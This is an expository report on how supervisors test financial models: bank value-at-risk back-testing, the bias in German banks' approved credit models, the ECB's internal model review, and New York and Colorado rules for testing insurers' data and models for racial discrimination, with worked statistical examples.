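The importance of the missed faults depends on how much money they involve. If results follow a normal distribution, a model with a 2% exception rate understates value-at-risk by about 12%, and one with a 3% rate by about 19%. The test is much better at finding large errors. An error that halved value-at-risk would lead to about 30 exceptions a year if the bank tested the affected portfolio separately. The spreadsheet formula in the London Whale case probably halved volatility.

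These figures are unusual among supervisory tests because anyone can calculate them in advance. But they depend on the assumption that losses on different days are independent, and large losses tend to cluster in a financial crisis.

### Exceptions before and during the 2008 crisis

Before the crisis, banks had too few exceptions. In a 2008 paper, Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks, when accurate 99% estimates would have produced about 74. The back-test does not penalize this, since zero exceptions is a green result however many years it continues. Overstating risk means a bank must hold more capital, but it also helps the bank avoid difficult questions from its supervisor.

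Federal Reserve economists James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń later examined large US banks and found the same caution before the crisis, but during the crisis exceptions were too frequent and clustered. The Swiss bank UBS reported 50 exceptions for 2008, twenty times the expected number.

The way banks estimate value-at-risk is part of the explanation. In historical simulation, a common method, a bank applies each of the past year's daily market movements to its current portfolio and takes one of the worst results as its estimate. After a calm year, the estimate is low, and it stays low for the first weeks of a crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń found that a statistical model that adjusts quickly to recent volatility would have produced fewer exceptions, and without the clustering.

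The test detected the problem only after the losses had started, and the resulting increase in capital requirements came when banks could least afford it. The supervisor also had to decide whether the model was flawed or the market was unusual. Under the 1996 framework, an unexpected bout of volatility doesn't necessarily mean a model needs redesigning. That is reasonable for an ordinary bad month, but capital is meant to cover losses during unexpected volatility.

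### The test under later Basel rules

The Basel Committee now lists the 1996 framework as superseded, but its 2019 standard on market risk keeps the count and the three zones. The main change is that capital now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, so the size of extreme losses matters as well as their frequency. Banks still back-test value-at-risk, because counting exceptions is easier than checking an average of rare losses. The basic multiplier is now 1.5, with additions between 0.20 and 0.50, and the bank must use whichever of the actual and hypothetical results gives more exceptions.

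Each trading desk must also pass. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99% confidence, or more than 30 at 97.5%, must use a standard formula instead of the model. This limit is lenient, since by the binomial calculation a desk with a true exception rate of 3% would have more than 12 exceptions in only about 4% of years.

A second desk-level test is probably more useful than the back-test. The bank compares the daily profits implied by its risk model with those from the system its traders use to price their positions. If the risk model leaves out something that affects prices, the two series will diverge on ordinary days as well as on days of large losses. The comparison therefore uses all 250 days, whereas the back-test gets most of its information from a handful. Adoption has been slow, and the EU has postponed its new market-risk charges more than once.

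### German banks' approved credit models

Most banks can lose far more on loans than on trading. Since 2007, the Basel II rules have allowed banks to use their own models for credit risk too. The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The lower this estimate, the less capital the bank needs. A formula turns the probability into a risk weight, and the loan multiplied by its risk weight is added to the bank's risk-weighted assets. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% adds €50 million, so with a capital requirement of 8% the bank needs €4 million of capital for it.

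The Basel rules set no zones for these estimates. In Germany, supervisors examined each model before approving it, and banks then had to validate it every year and adjust it if its forecasts were inconsistent with actual defaults. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether this worked, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

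Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach, and they did so gradually because supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore estimated default probabilities for two kinds of loans: those where the estimate affected its capital, and those where a fixed formula determined the capital instead. Many firms borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan of each kind, so both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default in the next year.

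For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. They were also lower than actual default rates. Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimate for loans under approved models was 1.8%, but actual default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0% a year. For the banks' other loans, the average estimate was 2.6%, with actual default rates of 1.9% to 2.6%. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital required for the loans under approved models by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

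Defaults exceeded the estimates every year to 2012, although the German economy began to recover in 2009, and the estimates that had no effect on capital showed no such shortfall. This pattern is hard to explain by arguing that the models should forecast a long-run average, which defaults would naturally exceed in a recession. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firm. The approved models were better than the others at ranking borrowers from safe to risky, which makes their error in the overall level of defaults more striking. Their better ranking is also a reason to doubt that the shortfall arose because supervisors approved some portfolios earlier than others for reasons related to risk.

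The study doesn't show that banks falsified their estimates, and it is explicitly not about outright fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly. The bias was larger among loans that banks made in the year after the reform than among those from the year before. The models seem to have become less reliable once banks had a reason to prefer low estimates. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under approved models, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment patterns and company accounts for a fairly small part of the sample.

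The banks' annual validation should have found this gap, but a single bank has much less data than the researchers, who had more than 50,000 loans under approved models in 2008 alone. In a hypothetical portfolio of 500 firms with an estimated default probability of 1.8% and a true one of 2.8%, the bank expects nine defaults and gets fourteen on average. If it treats 15 or more defaults as a warning, it will get a false alarm in about 4% of years when its estimate is right, and will detect the error in only about 43% of years when the true rate is 2.8%. Detection is harder in practice because firms tend to default together. A supervisor who pools results from many banks can find a bias that each bank could reasonably dismiss as bad luck.

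Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favour simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without weighting them by risk. A bank can't use an optimistic model to reduce the capital this ratio requires. But the ratio requires the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, which gives banks a reason to prefer the risky one.

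### Benchmarking, and the banks' reply

Supervisors can compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower without waiting for defaults. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks and their supervisors, organises such comparisons every year. For market risk, each bank runs its own model on hypothetical portfolios specified by the EBA. For credit risk, banks report their estimates for a common list of borrowers and for their own portfolios. National supervisors must investigate banks whose results differ greatly from their peers' results.

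In a 2013 Basel Committee study cited by Behn and colleagues, banks' estimates varied widely even for the same exposures. But benchmarking doesn't show which bank is right. If nine banks put a firm's probability of default at 0.3% and a tenth puts it at 0.9%, the tenth looks like the outlier even if 0.9% is correct, and it may feel pressure to lower its estimate. To limit this risk, EU legislators told supervisors not to take corrective action that would encourage herd behaviour or push banks towards one preferred method. Benchmarking would also probably have missed the German bias if all the banks in the comparison were using approved models, since they all had the same reason to prefer low estimates.

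Banks reply that their results differ because they take different risks. A bank that lends to established manufacturers, for example, should not have the same average risk weight as one that lends to property developers. In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average credit risk weights to differences in the banks' mix of assets, and the rest to the practices of banks and supervisors.

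The reply is also partly convincing when two banks lend to the same firm. One may hold better collateral or be better at recovering bad debts, so it should expect to lose less after a default. The reply is much less convincing for the probability of default, which is a property of the firm. Banks with different data can still honestly disagree about it, but honest disagreement should produce errors in both directions. It doesn't explain why the estimates were lower when they reduced the capital a bank had to hold.

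### The European Central Bank's on-site review

To find out why a model gives a low number, a supervisor usually has to inspect the model itself. From 2017 to 2019, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. These covered every approved market-risk model except a few specialised types. There were too many credit models to inspect them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst, partly on the evidence of the EBA's benchmarking.

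The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them in the two highest of four severity classes. The ECB estimated that its restrictions on models and the model changes it approved during the review would together raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total covered by the models it inspected.

Only recalculation could have revealed some of these faults, because a file with a complete description of the method, a full set of data and a signed validation report could still contain a default rate that was too low. Banks must estimate long-run default rates by averaging the rates for individual years. In an ECB example, a bank's loan book grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its annual default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The average of the annual rates is 3.1%. Several banks had instead divided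 all defaults by all borrowers, which here gives more weight to the recent good years and produces 2.7%.

The inspectors also found faults in the back-test itself, which accounted for 159 of the more than 900 findings from 31 investigations of market-risk models. Many banks had not clearly defined the fees and commissions that they had to exclude from actual profit, or had included them anyway. Others had no profit figure for some dates, traded on local holidays without counting those days, or ran the test on the wrong number of days. The error rates in the binomial table assume correct inputs, so a green result is much weaker evidence if fee income has offset losses that would otherwise have counted as exceptions.

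Banks had some discretion even in how they calculated the 99% level in the estimate. Nineteen of the 31 banks used historical simulation, and most of the 31 used about a year of data. The worst 1% of 250 trading days is two and a half days, so a bank must decide which of its worst results to use or how to interpolate between them. Eight banks used a definition that gave them a lower capital requirement than the simple method in the ECB's guide, and eight used a more cautious one.

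The ECB used its findings on market-risk models to set additions to the same multiplier that the back-test affects. Across the 30 banks, the addition for value-at-risk averaged 0.63, about as much as a bank would incur for seven exceptions. Eight of the banks had a lower addition than before the review. Inspectors' judgements about a model's quality can therefore have serious consequences for a bank's capital even without bad trading days.

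Alongside these investigations, the ECB reviewed governance, validation and documentation at 55 banks, mainly through questionnaires and documents, with short visits. It found 639 deviations from its expectations but made only 45 formal findings, less than one per bank, whereas the average market-risk investigation produced 29. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the reviews covered different subjects. Almost half of the 55 banks had missing or incomplete guidelines on how to document models. The ECB believes such matters generally affect the variation in risk-weighted assets less than modelling choices do, though it concedes it can't demonstrate this.

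The ECB concluded that on-site work, though expensive, is the most effective way to detect weaknesses in models. The evidence supports this, but it comes from the ECB, which ran the project, and nobody knows how many faults the inspectors missed. The number of findings also overstates how many errors banks had made, because some findings resulted from earlier differences in how national supervisors had interpreted the rules, and others concerned standards that were not yet binding. But the count leaves out faults that banks removed by improving or abandoning models in anticipation of an inspection.

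The increase in risk-weighted assets isn't a precise measure of past error either. Where inspectors had serious doubts about a bank's estimated losses after default but could not quantify the error, the ECB often imposed a minimum value from the standard rules. In a simulation using benchmarking data, these measures brought banks' estimates considerably closer together. This was partly inevitable because several banks now had the same minimum, and it doesn't show that the new estimates are more accurate. The ECB accepted that models should give different results when the underlying risks differ, and a common minimum can also remove some of those legitimate differences.

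The ECB's demands on banks depended heavily on how precise the rule was. Where the regulations prescribed a calculation, as they did for default rates, the ECB was more likely to order a change to the model, often with a direct effect on capital. Where the regulations let banks design their own approach, the ECB often asked for better documentation, analysis or justification.

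## Testing insurers for unfair discrimination in New York and Colorado

An insurance supervisor who suspects that a model discriminates can't settle the question by waiting for a count, as a bank supervisor can when checking an estimate of defaults. Most insurers don't record their customers' race. Their business also depends on charging different people different prices, so someone first has to define which differences are unfair. US insurance law generally lets a life insurer charge smokers more, because they die sooner, but forbids different prices for people who present the same risk. States also list characteristics, usually including race, that insurers may not use.

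External data, such as credit scores and addresses, makes both rules harder to apply because it can help predict when someone will die but can also correlate closely with race. New York's supervisor responded by describing the reasoning insurers should follow and document, but didn't say how large a gap between groups is too large. Colorado's supervisor proposed exact limits in 2023 but still hasn't adopted them.

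### New York's two letters

The New York Department of Financial Services began by investigating what data life insurers were using. It found that they used community data on mortality, smoking and addiction, and information on home ownership, credit, education, professional licences and court records, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019). Some vendors also claimed to predict a person's health from sources such as shopping history or a photograph.

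In January 2019, the New York Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 1. As the law firm Locke Lord (2019) summarised it, a life insurer should not use external data or a model unless it can independently establish that the process uses no prohibited characteristic and that the resulting guidelines don't discriminate unfairly. Insurers that buy scores from vendors therefore can't rely on the vendor's assurance or use trade secrecy as an excuse. Carlton Fields' *NY DFS Delivers an Icy Blast to Insurers Using External Data Sources* called the department's views "chilling" and compared them with existing law, including on disparate impact, where a neutral practice has unequal results.

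The 2019 letter left insurers to work out how to establish any of this. Circular Letter No. 7 (July 11, 2024) sets out a method for doing so in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and pricing. It applies to all insurers authorised in New York, including health maintenance organisations, according to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*.

An insurer should first be able to show that an external data source doesn't serve as a proxy for a protected class, meaning a stand-in that leads to unlawful discrimination. It can test for a correlation between the source and the class using data it already holds, or by inferring people's race with an accepted statistical method. If it finds a correlation, it should consider whether it has a legitimate business need for the source.

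A three-step assessment of the results follows:

1. The insurer measures whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class or on similarly situated customers. If it finds none, it can stop.
2. If it finds one, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Without one, it must change how it uses the data or model and test again.
3. Even with a good explanation, it searches for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs. If it finds one, it should switch.

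These steps resemble the order of argument in a US employment discrimination case. In such a case, the employee has to prove the adverse effect and usually that a better alternative exists, but in New York the insurer investigates all three questions itself.

The department suggests several metrics for the first step. Insurers can calculate the impact ratio, the odds of refusal for one group relative to another, or the standardised difference between average outcomes. They can use z-tests and t-tests to see whether chance could explain a gap. They can also estimate how a change in one variable affects the probability of a bad outcome, and identify which variables drive the gap. The department encourages insurers to use more than one metric. It also expects them to explain in words how each variable logically relates to risk.

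Alston & Bird (2024) say that insurers must complete and document the three-step assessment. But a circular letter interprets the law, so an examiner who wants a penalty must still show that the insurer violated a statute. The letter provides firm evidence on some points and very little on others.

| Expectation | What an examiner can check | Is there a clear way to fail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory and model documentation | Whether the files exist and match the systems in use | Yes |
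| Assessment before launch and after material changes | Dates of tests against dates of launch and changes | Yes |
| Oversight of vendors | Written standards, and contracts with audit rights where available | Partly; the insurer can argue that audit rights weren't available |
| Specific reasons for an adverse decision | A sample of letters against the data used | Yes |
| No disproportionate adverse effect | The insurer's metrics | No threshold |
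| Legitimate, lawful and fair explanation | The insurer's argument and evidence | No threshold |
| Search for a less discriminatory alternative | Whether a record of the search exists | No minimum effort, and no limit on how much accuracy an insurer must give up |

The notices to consumers are among the easier parts to test. An insurer should disclose whether it uses AI systems and data from outside vendors, and tell people they can ask which data led to the decision. If it refuses coverage or charges a higher price, it has to give specific reasons, much as lenders do when they refuse credit.

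The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) published a draft of its circular letter in January 2024 and received comments from insurers, trade associations, advisory firms and universities, according to the Workforce Bulletin. The law firm Alston & Bird reported in *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024) that the final text closely follows the draft, with several differences. Neither version sets a numerical threshold for an acceptable gap between groups.

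### Colorado's statute and governance rule

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* became law in July 2021. It defines unfair discrimination to include using external data, or a model that relies on it, when three conditions hold: the data correlates with a protected characteristic such as race, its use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, and that outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

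The last condition allows some unequal results. If one group pays 20% more for car insurance and costs insurers 20% more in claims, the gap may be lawful. An examiner therefore needs data on losses as well as prices.

The legislators told the insurance commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance on how insurers can show they have tested for unfair discrimination. They also wanted insurers to have a reasonable time to fix a problem and a way to keep using data that the state has already assessed and cleared. They did not require insurers to ask customers about race, and they largely exempted traditional medical and family information from testing unless an insurer combines it with external data in a model.

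The Colorado Division of Insurance's governance rule for life insurers took effect in November 2023. *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the rule to car insurers and health plans from October 15, 2025. Health plans that use models covered by the rule to help decide whether to deny or modify treatment requests must also make a medical provider ultimately responsible for those decisions.

Most of the rule lists records the insurer must keep: governing principles, an inventory with version control, explanations of changes, monitoring for model drift, a process for choosing vendors and an annual review. The insurer remains responsible for a vendor's model, but the vendor can send documents straight to the Division, which lets it keep trade secrets from the insurer. Each year the insurer files a report of at most ten pages, and an officer signs a statement of compliance. An officer who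 can't sign must submit a corrective action plan. Insurers that use no external data must file a signed statement saying so.

An examiner can check the content of these files as well as their headings, for example by comparing the inventory with the scores an insurer actually buys. A senior person who signs falsely also takes on a specific kind of responsibility. But the rule links the duty to fix discrimination to tests established by the Division, which hasn't established any. The rule also covers only race, although the statute protects other characteristics, such as sex, religion and disability.

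### The draft test, with an example

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* supplies the missing test, but only for life insurance. Insurers would infer whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White. They would then use logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to compare the approval rate for White applicants with the rate for each of the other groups. They could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.

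A gap would count only if it were statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. This means that if the groups had equal rates, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If a significant gap were below five percentage points, the insurer could stop testing. If it were five points or more, the insurer would have to test individual variables.

Suppose a life insurer approves 3,520 of 4,000 applicants inferred to be White and 405 of 500 applicants inferred to be Black. Ignoring the control variables, the approval rates are 88% and 81%, a difference of 7 percentage points.

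| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rates | 3,520 / 4,000 and 405 / 500 | 88% and 81% |
| Gap | 88% − 81% | 7 percentage points |
| Significance | z-test for two proportions | z = 4.4, p ≈ 0.00001 |
| Impact ratio | 81 / 88 | 0.92 |
| Odds ratio for refusal | (19 / 81) / (12 / 88) | 1.72 |

Under Colorado's draft, the insurer must go on to the variable test because the gap is statistically significant and exceeds five percentage points.

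In New York, the result depends on which metric the insurer emphasises. An impact ratio of 0.92 would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule, but the odds of refusal are 72% higher for the Black group. An insurer that follows the department's letter in good faith would probably treat a highly significant seven-point gap as an adverse effect and look for an explanation. It might find that the model uses court judgments and that people with judgments against them die younger. It would then have to try alternatives. If a model without court judgments cut the gap to four points and predicted deaths almost as well, the insurer should adopt it, though the department doesn't specify how close the predictions must be.

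Colorado's fixed thresholds can also end testing when a gap affects many applicants. Suppose a large insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 86% of 20,000 Black applicants. It would stop testing because the gap is four points, although approving Black applicants at the 90% rate would have meant 800 fewer refusals. In New York, it would still have to decide whether that gap is an adverse effect.

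Small insurers could pass for the opposite reason. With 400 White applicants and 50 Black applicants, approval rates of 88% and 80% give a p-value of about 0.11, so the insurer would not have to test further despite the eight-point gap. If the underlying gap were seven points, as in the main example, an insurer of this size would get a significant result only about three times in ten. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a US professional body, raised this problem in its comments on the draft and asked what insurers should do when they have too little data.

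The draft partly deals with small samples by pooling each year's applications with those from earlier years, but this would make new faults harder to detect. If an insurer with the same number of applications each year had no gap for four years and then introduced a model with a 15-point gap, its pooled gap after the fifth year would be only three points.

A separate test for premiums uses the price per $1,000 of cover. The insurer has to test individual variables only if a group's price is at least 5% above the average for all policies, including the group's own. If two groups of equal size pay $2.18 and $2.00, the first pays 9% more than the second but only 4.3% more than the overall average of $2.09, so the insurer passes.

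Insurers also have discretion over which controls to use. They "may" include any of the five permitted controls, so they could run all 32 combinations and report the most favourable result. They would have to disclose which controls they used, and an examiner with the data could re-run the other combinations. The Academy asked why the Division had left out health history, an obvious reason to refuse life insurance. Without it, the first stage could flag an insurer that treats equally healthy people alike.

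### Inferring race from names and addresses

Insurers would infer race with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. An older method, BISG, combines the racial make-up of a surname in census data with the make-up of the neighbourhood. BIFSG adds the first name. The formula is

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

where r is a racial group, s the surname, f the first name and g the area. P(f | r) is the share of group r with that first name, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in that area.

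In this simplified, invented example, an applicant is either White or Black. People with the applicant's surname are 70% White and 30% Black. The first name belongs to 1 in 1,000 White people and 2 in 1,000 Black people. The applicant's census block is home to 2 in every 10 million White Americans and 8 in every 10 million Black Americans. Multiplying the three figures for each group, without the common factor of 10 million, gives 0.70 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.0014 for White and 0.30 × 0.002 × 8 = 0.0048 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.0048 / (0.0014 + 0.0048), or 77%.

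An analyst can keep that probability or label the applicant Black. If the probabilities are accurate, the label would be wrong for 23 of every 100 such applicants. The Academy warned that this choice, and the choice of census year, could change an insurer's test result. The formula also assumes that name and address are unrelated within a racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

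*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows how errors in inferred race affect a regression like Colorado's. Each inferred group is a mixture of true groups, so its measured result is a weighted average of their results. This tends to shrink the measured differences between groups, even when most labels are correct.

Suppose an insurer has 9,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants, and the method mislabels 300 of each, so 94% of the labels are correct. Of the 1,000 people labeled Black, 700 are Black. If the true approval rates are again 88% and 81%, and labeling errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rate for people labeled Black is 0.70 × 81% + 0.30 × 88% = 83.1%. For people labeled White, it is 87.8%. The measured gap is therefore 4.7 points instead of seven, and Colorado's draft would let the insurer stop testing.

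Labelling errors can also inflate the gap if they are related to approval. Black applicants who live in mostly White areas are more likely to be labelled White, and they may also be richer and more likely to be approved. White applicants in poorer, mostly Black areas may be labelled Black and refused more often. Suppose the insurer approves 92% of mislabelled Black applicants, 82% of correctly labelled Black applicants and 79% of mislabelled White applicants, while the overall approval rate for White applicants is still 88%.

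| | True gap | Measured gap | Result under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors unrelated to approval | 7.0 points | 4.7 points | Testing stops |
| Errors related to approval | 3.0 points | 7.3 points | Variable test required |

Real data contain errors of both kinds. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to average car insurance premiums by ZIP code. They found that errors in inferred race varied with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions, and remained correlated with premiums after they added controls. Inferred race could make disparities look smaller or larger, depending on the analysis. Of the earlier studies they review, two on mortgages found that BISG overstated gaps, while later work on loan approvals found the opposite. Greenwald and colleagues, cited in *STRATA* (2025), found that proxy errors biased the measured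 approval gap in small-business lending by up to 43%.

Using race probabilities instead of assigning labels can still bias estimates of racial disparity. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimates are biased unless the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same surname, location and other recorded factors. That condition fails when an insurer's decisions track race in some further way, which is what a supervisor most wants to detect. The paper offers a correction that uses surnames, but *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) gives a reason why it may not fully work. Women who marry someone of another race and take their spouse's surname can get the wrong label, and they may differ from other women in ways that affect the outcome.

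An insurer could estimate how often its race labels are wrong by asking a sample of customers to state their race voluntarily and comparing their answers with the labels. Without that estimate, neither a significance test nor a five-point threshold can correct for the errors.

### The test for individual variables

An insurer with a significant gap of at least five points would next run two regressions on its own decisions. One would include every underwriting variable, and the other would add the inferred racial groups. If the coefficient of an external variable differs between the two, the Division would deem that variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer would have to fix it. The draft sets no minimum size for the difference.

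For the premium test, which uses ordinary linear regression, the difference follows a simple formula. With one racial group for simplicity,

b₁ = b₂ + c × d

where b₁ is the variable's coefficient without race, b₂ is its coefficient with race, c is the remaining price difference for the group, and d measures how membership of the group changes with the variable. Suppose each ten-point fall in an external score adds 2.0 cents to the price when race is in the regression. The group pays 15 cents more after all other variables, and a ten-point fall in the score raises the probability of belonging to it by two percentage points. Without race in the regression, the score's coefficient is 2.0 + 15 × 0.02 = 2.3 cents. Under the draft, that difference of 0.3 cents would be enough to condemn the score.

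In real data, c and d are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every external variable would fail. The Academy made the same basic objection, that adding variables to a regression often changes the other coefficients. It offered to help set a threshold.

Even with a threshold, the test would have a deeper problem, because it examines the insurer's prices instead of its customers' risk. Insurers calculate prices from a formula that doesn't include race. If the regression contains every variable in that formula and has the same form, it reproduces the prices exactly. The racial group then adds nothing, so c is zero, and even a variable that works entirely as a proxy for race passes. If the regression only approximates the formula, c will probably differ from zero, and variables fail. The result therefore depends heavily on how closely the regression matches the insurer's formula.

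An analyst looking for a proxy would do better to run the two regressions on deaths or claims. If a credit score predicts deaths much less well once race is in the regression, much of its apparent predictive power came from its link to race. Using deaths or claims would also fit the statute, under which an outcome is unfair only if it exceeds what losses and costs justify. Life insurers would need data from many years or many companies, because few of their recent customers have died.

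### Three years without a testing rule

The Division released its draft on September 28, 2023, and planned to receive the first test reports by April 1, 2024. In June 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, presented a rival draft, according to Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025) in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*. The rival draft would have given insurers more freedom to choose how to infer race. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed that flexibility but questioned whether Colorado had enough life insurance applications for a regression.

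The governance rule already requires insurers to describe the quantitative tests they have run. In October 2024, the Colorado Division of Insurance waived this requirement because there was no rule on how to test. The Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to the 2024 and 2025 reports and said that the Division expected test descriptions in later ones. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a version issued on June 10, 2026 drops that deadline, extends the waiver to car and health insurers, and keeps it in place for each type of insurance until the Division adopts a testing rule.

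Colorado's Division of Insurance does not appear to have adopted its numerical test by early December 2026, so no insurer can have failed it. Insurers must still comply with the statute and keep the governance records, and officers must still sign.

### What examinations can reveal

Outsiders would have trouble finding out what Colorado's examiners learn from those records. The 2021 statute makes documents that the Division obtains or creates for this purpose confidential, exempts them from open records laws and subpoenas, and bars plaintiffs from using them in private lawsuits. The commissioner can still use them in an enforcement action and publish aggregated data. New York publishes finished examination reports, but insurers can ask the state to withhold trade secrets in the underlying files.

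Confidentiality probably makes insurers more willing to test candidly, since a plaintiff's lawyer can't obtain the results from the Division. But researchers can't re-run the tests or count the faults that examiners missed, so they can't use public information to estimate what share of faults either regime detects.

Customers have gone to court instead. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 US legal actions over algorithms. They include a settled case over Allstate's credit scoring of insurance applicants, and a case alleging that State Farm's software subjected Black homeowners' claims to greater scrutiny for fraud. The State Farm allegation would fall outside both New York's letter, which covers underwriting and pricing, and Colorado's draft test.

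Outside these two regimes, the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking has examined car insurance premiums for racial differences. Its *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* used BIFSG to infer the race of drivers on policies from 2019 to 2021 that covered one driver and one vehicle. The average annual premium was $705 for drivers inferred to be White and $1,031 for those inferred to be Black. After the department accounted for age, driving record, coverage and other factors, the gap fell only from $326 to $271.

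An earlier examination of some insurers' models found that they worked as intended and contained nothing that would directly introduce bias, but it couldn't establish whether unintentional bias was present. The outcome test therefore revealed a gap that the model review had not measured. The department also asked insurers how they had checked their rating factors, and none described trying to find out whether a factor was correlated with race, an answer that would by itself count against an insurer in New York.

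It is much less clear whether the gap is unfair. In the policies the department could match with claims, Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as White drivers but had 2.38 times the losses. Insurers paid out 60 cents per dollar of premium for Black drivers and 36 cents for White drivers. On average, Black drivers' premiums were lower relative to their losses than White drivers' were, so the overall gap would be hard to call unfair under Colorado's definition. An individual rating factor could still be an unjustified proxy for race, and the department had no data on credit scores or home ownership discounts. It also used a single racial label for each driver and did not audit the insurers' data.

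The department set no threshold for an acceptable gap. Its officials suggested further research into why claims differ, including the effects of road conditions and law enforcement. Consumer advocates wanted faster action. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), Douglas Heller, the group's director of insurance, said the findings should spur changes in the District, which requires every driver to buy insurance.

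### Prices, losses and the dispute over what to test

Life insurers have objected to Colorado's approach from the start. Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* reports that Brian Bayerle, an actuary at their trade association, called an early draft of the governance rule "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable, and doubted that the required information would allow useful analysis. His criticism is fair when applied to the later variable test, but it is less persuasive against numerical tests in general, because an insurer that can choose its own metric and threshold can usually find a combination it passes.

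Consumer advocates care more about results than about method. While Colorado legislators were considering the bill, J. Robert Hunter, then director of insurance at the Consumer Federation of America, argued that it would "identify and root out the systemic biases" in the market (Consumer Federation of America, 2021). On this view, a high premium harms a customer whether or not anyone intended it. But the legislators passed a narrower definition, which allows differences that match losses.

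After a stakeholder meeting, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test in life insurance, because many factors outside the models affect them. But customers pay the premium, and a supervisor who tested only the model's score could miss unfairness introduced between the score and the premium. The Academy's *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) makes a stronger claim about car insurance, that nobody can establish unfair discrimination by looking at premiums without also looking at losses.

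The Academy was commenting on a data request the Division planned to send to car insurers as a step towards a testing rule. The Division wanted data on claims as well as premiums. The Academy recommended matching the two for each type of coverage and adding customers' coordinates so that analysts could attach census data. Car insurers see claims within months or a few years, not decades, so the Division could check whether a group's extra premiums exceed its extra losses. The 2023 life insurance draft has no such comparison.

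## The US insurance commissioners' AI questionnaire

New York and Colorado wrote their own rules for insurers' models, but about half of US states have started from a shared text. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the heads of state insurance departments coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI for states to issue to their insurers. The bulletin tells insurers to run a written AI governance programme that emphasises transparency, fairness and risk management, according to NAIC's *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners*. It has no legal force of its own and doesn't define bias or harm, as Hilton (2026) reported in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*.

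An examiner with only the bulletin knows that a programme should exist, but not what to ask for. An NAIC working group began drafting a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, in 2025 and renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in the summer of 2026. The supplement is optional for examiners and isn't a certification, a rating or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, began trying it on insurers in March 2026.

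### The four exhibits

NAIC (2026) released version 5.0 of the questionnaire at the end of August. Examiners can begin with Exhibit A, stop there if the answers suggest little risk, and drop questions that don't fit a narrow examination.

Exhibit A is a grid with a row for each area of business, such as marketing, underwriting, claims and reserves (the money an insurer sets aside for future claims). In each row, the insurer enters how many AI systems it uses and how many it introduced recently. It also enters how many models in those systems have a "direct consumer impact", meaning they can help determine someone's eligibility, premium or claim, and how many have a "material financial impact", meaning they can affect the insurer's finances by more than a set amount. In a second part of the exhibit, the insurer lists its models and gives its own risk rating for each.

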